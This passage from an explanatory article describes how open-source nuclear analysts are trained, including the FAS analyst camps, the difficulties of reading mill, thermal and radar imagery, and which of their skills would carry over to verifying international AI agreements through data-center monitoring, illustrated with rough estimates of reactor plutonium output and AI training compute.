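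Two younger analysts left CNS for other organizations that study weapons. Decker Eveleth was a graduate research assistant there when he appeared on the podcast Nukes of Hazard in September 2023. He is now an associate research analyst at CNA, a research organization near Washington, where he works on nuclear policy, illicit activity and remote sensing (CNA's *Decker Eveleth*). Daihan Cheng, another former graduate assistant, joined ONN to study nuclear disinformation through open-source research and network analysis (Open Nuclear Network's *Daihan Cheng*). She also co-wrote the 2025 article with Pan on governing AI, a contribution to the AI literature that a count of AI jobs would not include.

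### Why it takes years to learn

Many of these people learned on the job. The Geo4Nonpro report includes biographies of eight of its nine authors, and four of the eight were still students. Only one, the undergraduate Octave Lepinard, was studying computer science, along with geology. Dill had analyzed radiological threats for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton.

To make training less haphazard, the Federation of American Scientists ran its first week-long camp for nuclear analysts in Washington from July 6 to 12, 2025, for more than two dozen people from across the United States. The organization wrote that a newcomer can take years to become highly competent because the work is "as much art as science". Analysts have to recognize particular vehicles from space, tell nuclear storage sites from ordinary ones and judge their sources, which requires broad knowledge of nuclear policy and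 operations.

Searching for uranium mills requires this kind of knowledge. Uranium and copper mills use much of the same equipment, so an analyst who has learned only what a mill looks like will confuse them. Liu and colleagues advise looking for an electrowinning plant, a large building where an electric current draws dissolved metal out of a solution. Copper mills usually have one and uranium mills rarely do, so Liu and colleagues write that finding one can rule out uranium with fairly high certainty. An ion-exchange plant points strongly to uranium. But their own picture of an electrowinning plant comes from Olympic Dam, an Australian mine that produces both metals, where a beginner applying the rule mechanically would wrongly rule out uranium.

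Thermal images can mislead in similar ways. In one image of a mine near Fuzhou, China, a bright patch that could be mistaken for working machinery was a steep hillside facing the sun. Sheet metal can look colder than it is because it reflects more light than its surroundings. Anyone using heat to tell whether a data center is running would have to learn to correct for the same effects.

Experts also need time to get used to a new sensor. CNS put a radar image of North Korea's nuclear test site on Geo4Nonpro in August 2018, and Hanham marked a few features to help people who had never worked with radar. When Hanham and colleagues wrote about it that October, no independent expert had annotated the image, although the test site was among the places users marked most often in ordinary pictures. They said radar was still new to most open-source researchers, including their own staff.

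The FAS camp first taught participants about cognitive biases and how to assess sources. They then learned to use flight trackers, the 3D modelling program Blender and mapping software such as Google Earth Pro and QGIS, as well as how to run advanced web searches and request government records. At the end they worked in groups on five problems, including the performance of a North Korean missile, the operating status of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power plant and the plutonium output of a reactor.

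A second camp, in Montreal in 2026, again took more than two dozen people, this time from about a dozen countries, including China, Indonesia and Kenya. This partly answers the complaint that North Americans and Europeans dominate the field. The organizers left surnames and job titles off the name tags to make it easier to ask basic questions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reflections from the 2026 FAS Nuclear Analysis Bootcamp*, one participant liked that people were honest about their mistakes and the limits of their methods. FAS plans a third camp for the summer of 2027.

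FAS reports very positive feedback from both camps but no test of participants' skills before and after. A week is also short for a skill that FAS says can take years to learn. The camps may matter more for introducing participants to people who can offer work or advice. Something similar happened in Vienna, where Elin Bergner took part in a mentoring program for young nuclear professionals. She later joined ONN as a research assistant and presented a case study at a two-day workshop that Fowler taught for the same program (Open Nuclear Network's *Marcy Fowler Presents at the VCDNP's Workshop*).

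### Which skills fit AI governance

People who work on verifying AI agreements can come from a different background. Anjay Friedman studies the verification of international AI agreements at RAND and mentors at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Friedman has a computer science degree and previously worked at Constellation and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, according to MATS's *Anjay Friedman*. Krawec has no computing degree, but three AI fellowships supported her.

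Two biographies are too few to show what employers ask of applicants, so the comparison below is with published work on AI verification. The requirements in job notices and calls for fellows, which are not compared here, may be higher or lower.

Much of a nuclear analyst's training applies directly to monitoring data centers. Analysts already know how to date construction from a series of images, compare a company's statements with what is on the ground, and look up permits and corporate records. Trade analysts who tracked valves through resellers can track chips the same way. Experience with inspections could also be useful if an AI agreement included them. In March 2023, UNIDIR staged a mock inspection to confirm that a military site held no nuclear warheads, and Shin and colleagues tested whether commercial satellite images could support it.

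The habit of listing other explanations carries over too. In their slides on nuclear test sites, Shin and colleagues warn that the same activity can have several causes, that few older images exist for comparison, and that new equipment may change the signs analysts expect to see. All three apply to data centers, where the next generation of chips may change how the cooling equipment looks.

The engineering is what a nuclear analyst would mostly have to add. One of the FAS exercises shows how much of the reasoning is shared. A common approximation for a reactor fuelled with natural uranium is:

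- plutonium in grams ≈ 0.9 × thermal power in megawatts × days at full power

A 25-megawatt reactor that ran at full power for 250 days would produce about 5.6 kilograms. An estimate of the computing used to train an AI model has a similar form:

- total operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of training × share of peak speed achieved

A data center with 100,000 H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days of training at 40% of peak speed. For both reactors and data centers, the analyst estimates the facility's capacity and how long it has been running, and images can help with both estimates. But someone trained on reactors wouldn't know what share of peak speed is realistic, or how to estimate the number of chips from the cooling fans.

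Analysts would next need to learn statistics and programming. Improving on Epoch AI's cooling model, for example, would require working with the data directly. The published descriptions of the FAS camps mention neither subject, though they don't list everything taught. Other parts of AI verification are even further from the analysts' training. Knowing what an enrichment plant looks like doesn't help with designing security features for chips or devices that monitor the traffic between them, which takes computer engineers.

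Nuclear specialists can also learn about AI without leaving their jobs. In April 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, chose 26 people from more than 100 applicants for a program that teaches nuclear practitioners about AI. They were to receive technical training in the San Francisco Bay Area and take part in policy exercises. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, which also paid for the first FAS camp, supported the program. The institute's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists members from the Pentagon, NATO, the national laboratories and NTI, but none of the 23 authors.

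One member, Sara Al-Sayed, helped create the artificial satellite images of nuclear plants. At the Union of Concerned Scientists, she studies how combining machine learning with satellite data affects nuclear stability and arms control verification, and how biased training data could distort what analysts see (Union of Concerned Scientists' *Sara Al-Sayed*). She has much of the technical knowledge that most of the CNS authors lacked, and she applies it to nuclear weapons.
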